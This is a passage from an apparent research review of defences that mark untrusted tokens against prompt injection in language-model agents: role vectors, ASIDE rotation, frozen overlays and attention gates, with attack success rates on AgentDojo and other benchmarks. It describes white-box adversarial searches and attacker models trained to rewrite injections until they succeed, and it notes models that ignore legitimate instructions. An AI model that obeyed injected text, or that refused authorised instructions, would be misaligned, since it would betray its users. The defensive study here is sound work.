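Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the vector of token *i* as it enters layer *j*, *k*ᵢ is the token's rank, and *S*ⱼ is the table for that layer. The method adds one more vector after the last layer. With three ranks, Llama-3.1-8B needs (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 extra numbers, about 0.005% of its parameter count.

Unlike Zverev and colleagues, Kariyappa and Suh trained their models on attacks. Simple injections then almost always failed with any kind of mark, even tags alone. To find a difference between the marks, they used an attacker who has the model's weights and searches for a string of tokens that makes a chosen reply more likely. The table gives the attack success rates after preference training, which shows the model a good and a bad reply to the same prompt.

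| Model | Tags | Role vectors at the input | Role vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Marking every layer worked best in all three models, but for Llama-3.1-8B the advantage over marking the input was only two or three attacks out of 208. The attacker's search ran for only 200 steps, and more steps were still helping, so a longer search would probably raise all of these attack success rates.

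The size of the role vectors also mattered. Qwen's internal vectors are much larger than Llama's, and the usual starting values for the role vectors were too small to change them much. The defence worked in Qwen only after the researchers made the starting values five times larger.

Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, separated the effect of a mark from the effect of changing the model. The software marks retrieved text, and at every layer except the first, a small trained network computes a change to each marked token from that token's current state:

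*h*′ = *h* + *f*(*h*)

The model's weights stay frozen. Penman compared this with a fixed vector at each layer, much like Kariyappa and Suh's design, and with fine-tuning on the same data. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The middle column is the share of stray instructions the model followed when they appeared among its real instructions, where it should follow them.

| Version | SEP score | Followed in the right place | Hijacking attacks that succeeded |
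|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned, no mark | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned, special tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |
| Frozen, fixed vector per layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Frozen, small network per layer | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

The fine-tuned model reached a high SEP score without any mark, but partly by ignoring stray instructions even where it should have followed them. The frozen versions still followed them there. Much of that advantage probably comes from freezing the weights rather than from the mark, because fine-tuning with special tokens lost nearly as much as fine-tuning without them. The SEP items also resemble the training data, as Penman acknowledges, so the hijacking attacks are a harder test.

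The same paper reports mistakes in the tools that other studies use. The published SEP grader can match a short telltale word inside an unrelated longer one, and this error lowers Penman's score from 98.8% to 97.2%. Penman also found three defects in the code that Zverev and colleagues used for one of their direct-attack tests, though not for the injection tests above.

### Larger models, agents and attackers who adapt

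Wu and colleagues, Zverev and colleagues, and Kariyappa and Suh did not test their designs in agents that use tools. *Heads of Security* applies ASIDE's rotation to gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that could already use tools, and tests the model as an agent on AgentDojo. Three of ASIDE's authors also worked on the newer paper, so a simple mistake in applying the method is less likely. The experiments cover several kinds of training data and fine-tuning, and include a control without the rotation.

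| Version of gpt-oss-20b | SEP instructions obeyed in the data | AgentDojo tasks solved, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Light fine-tuning, no rotation | 80.0% | 64.2% |
| Light fine-tuning, rotation | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, rotation | 8.7% | 9.5% |

The rotation still separated instructions from data, but the agent became almost useless. In 79 of the 95 tasks, the fully fine-tuned version never produced a working tool call. The control shows that fine-tuning alone didn't cause this. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but an attack can only succeed if the agent can use its tools.

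The model also had trouble reading rotated text. When a user asked for a summary of two emails, one of them about marketing videos for a property company, the model's summary included a made-up request for help with property tax credits. The original ASIDE models learned to follow instructions with the rotation already in place, whereas gpt-oss had learned on ordinary embeddings. Introducing the rotation earlier in training might avoid the damage, but would be much more expensive.

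Gentler marks did less harm to the model's performance. Penman's model copied all 500 marked test passages exactly. Changing the first layer had made copying worse, and the final design avoids doing so. Marking every tool output cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 12.8% to 0%, and the model solved almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

*Heads of Security* leaves token vectors alone and uses the mark to control attention. Each head learns a gate *g* between 0 and 1 for each combination of trusted text, untrusted text and template tokens. It multiplies the attention weight by the gate, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

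new weight of token *j* = *g*ⱼ *a*ⱼ / Σₖ *g*ₖ *a*ₖ

Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the user's request, 0.7 to Priya's email and 0.1 to the template. If the gate for untrusted text is 0.1 and the other gates are 1, multiplying each share by its gate gives 0.2, 0.07 and 0.1. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the request gets 0.54 of the attention, the email 0.19 and the template 0.27. Other heads can keep attending to the email, so the model can still summarise it. Training changes only the gates, which are 18,432 numbers in gpt-oss-20b and 46,080 in Llama-3.3-70B.

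The researchers trained attacker models to rewrite injections until they worked. The highest success rate was 97% against the original gpt-oss-20b and 10% against the gated version, and 99% and 1% for Llama-3.3-70B. These results are good, but the attackers trained against the gated models learned little because they almost never succeeded and so got little feedback. The strongest attacks on the gated models came from attackers trained against another defence, which suggests that better training could find stronger attacks.

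Attackers with access to the weights did better. They still needed about three times as much computation to reach 50% success against the gated gpt-oss-20b as against the original. On Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded on 7 of 20 tasks with the gates and 12 of 20 without them. Penman found a similar weakness. A search using the weights broke the frozen Qwen model on 72% of 50 items, and training the marks on such attacks lowered this to 14%. An attacker can't remove a mark but can write the surrounding text, which also affects how the model responds to the mark.

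The gated models had mixed results on ordinary agent tasks. The gated gpt-oss-20b solved 63.2% of AgentDojo tasks, about as many as the original, and the attack success rate fell from 23.8% to 1.1%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, gating reduced the share of tasks solved when there was no attack from 58.3% to 41.7% for gpt-oss-20b and from 33.7% to 18.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The gated Llama model followed the user's instructions almost every time in three-turn conversations, although its training contained only single turns.

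With the gates added to gpt-oss-20b, role probes also classified tool output much more accurately and gave injected commands lower user scores. This fits the idea that models obey injections because they mistake their source. But the researchers trained the new probes on text that carried the trust marks, so the probes may partly be detecting the gates' direct effects.

These designs provide less evidence about the full instruction hierarchy. Zverev and colleagues tested two roles and suggest further rotations for other roles. Kariyappa and Suh give system and user text the same rank, and *Heads of Security* treats both as trusted. Such marks can help a model ignore Priya's request, but they can't help it resolve a conflict between the system text and the user. Wu and colleagues gave the system and the user separate vectors, but only in models of 8 billion parameters. *Origin Is All You Need*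 (2026) proposes three changes to the transformer itself to enforce trust boundaries during generation.

### What a mark should mean

A mark affects behaviour only if the model learns to use it. Fine-tuning can teach the model to cancel an added vector, especially if the training data lets it identify the role another way. In the ASIDE experiments, a probe could identify the offset perfectly at the input, yet the offset hardly reduced attacks. A useful check is to swap only the marks after training, as Wu and colleagues did, and compare the resulting drop in performance with the method's total gain.

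The software also has to identify which tokens to mark. It can mark everything a tool returns, but it can't distinguish pasted text from the rest of a user's message. Zverev and colleagues limit their method to applications that already separate instructions from data. For pasted text, another program or model would first have to find where it starts and ends, and an attacker could try to mislead that program or model.

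Some tasks require the model to obey marked text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. In another, the user asks it to pay a bill that contains the payment instructions. *Heads of Security* gives the example of installing a software package, and acknowledges that strict separation suits only text that the user wants processed as data.

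When the user delegates authority to Priya's email, the software could remove the mark from it, but that would also unmark any line a stranger had added. Alternatively, the software could keep the mark and let the model decide which of the marked requests the user has authorised. The mark would then have to mean "this came from a tool", not "never obey this". Kariyappa and Suh, Penman, and *Heads of Security* all train their models to ignore instructions in marked text, which teaches the second meaning. An experimenter could teach the first by including examples in which the user delegates authority to marked text and otherwise identical examples in which the user asks only for a summary.

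Penman also trained marks that carry their own instruction, such as to answer in Spanish, which the model applies only to the marked text. The software then sets the instruction's scope directly, so the model no longer has to infer it from the wording. But someone still has to choose which text to mark. If the user asks the assistant to leave out everything below Priya's signature, for example, the software must first find the signature.
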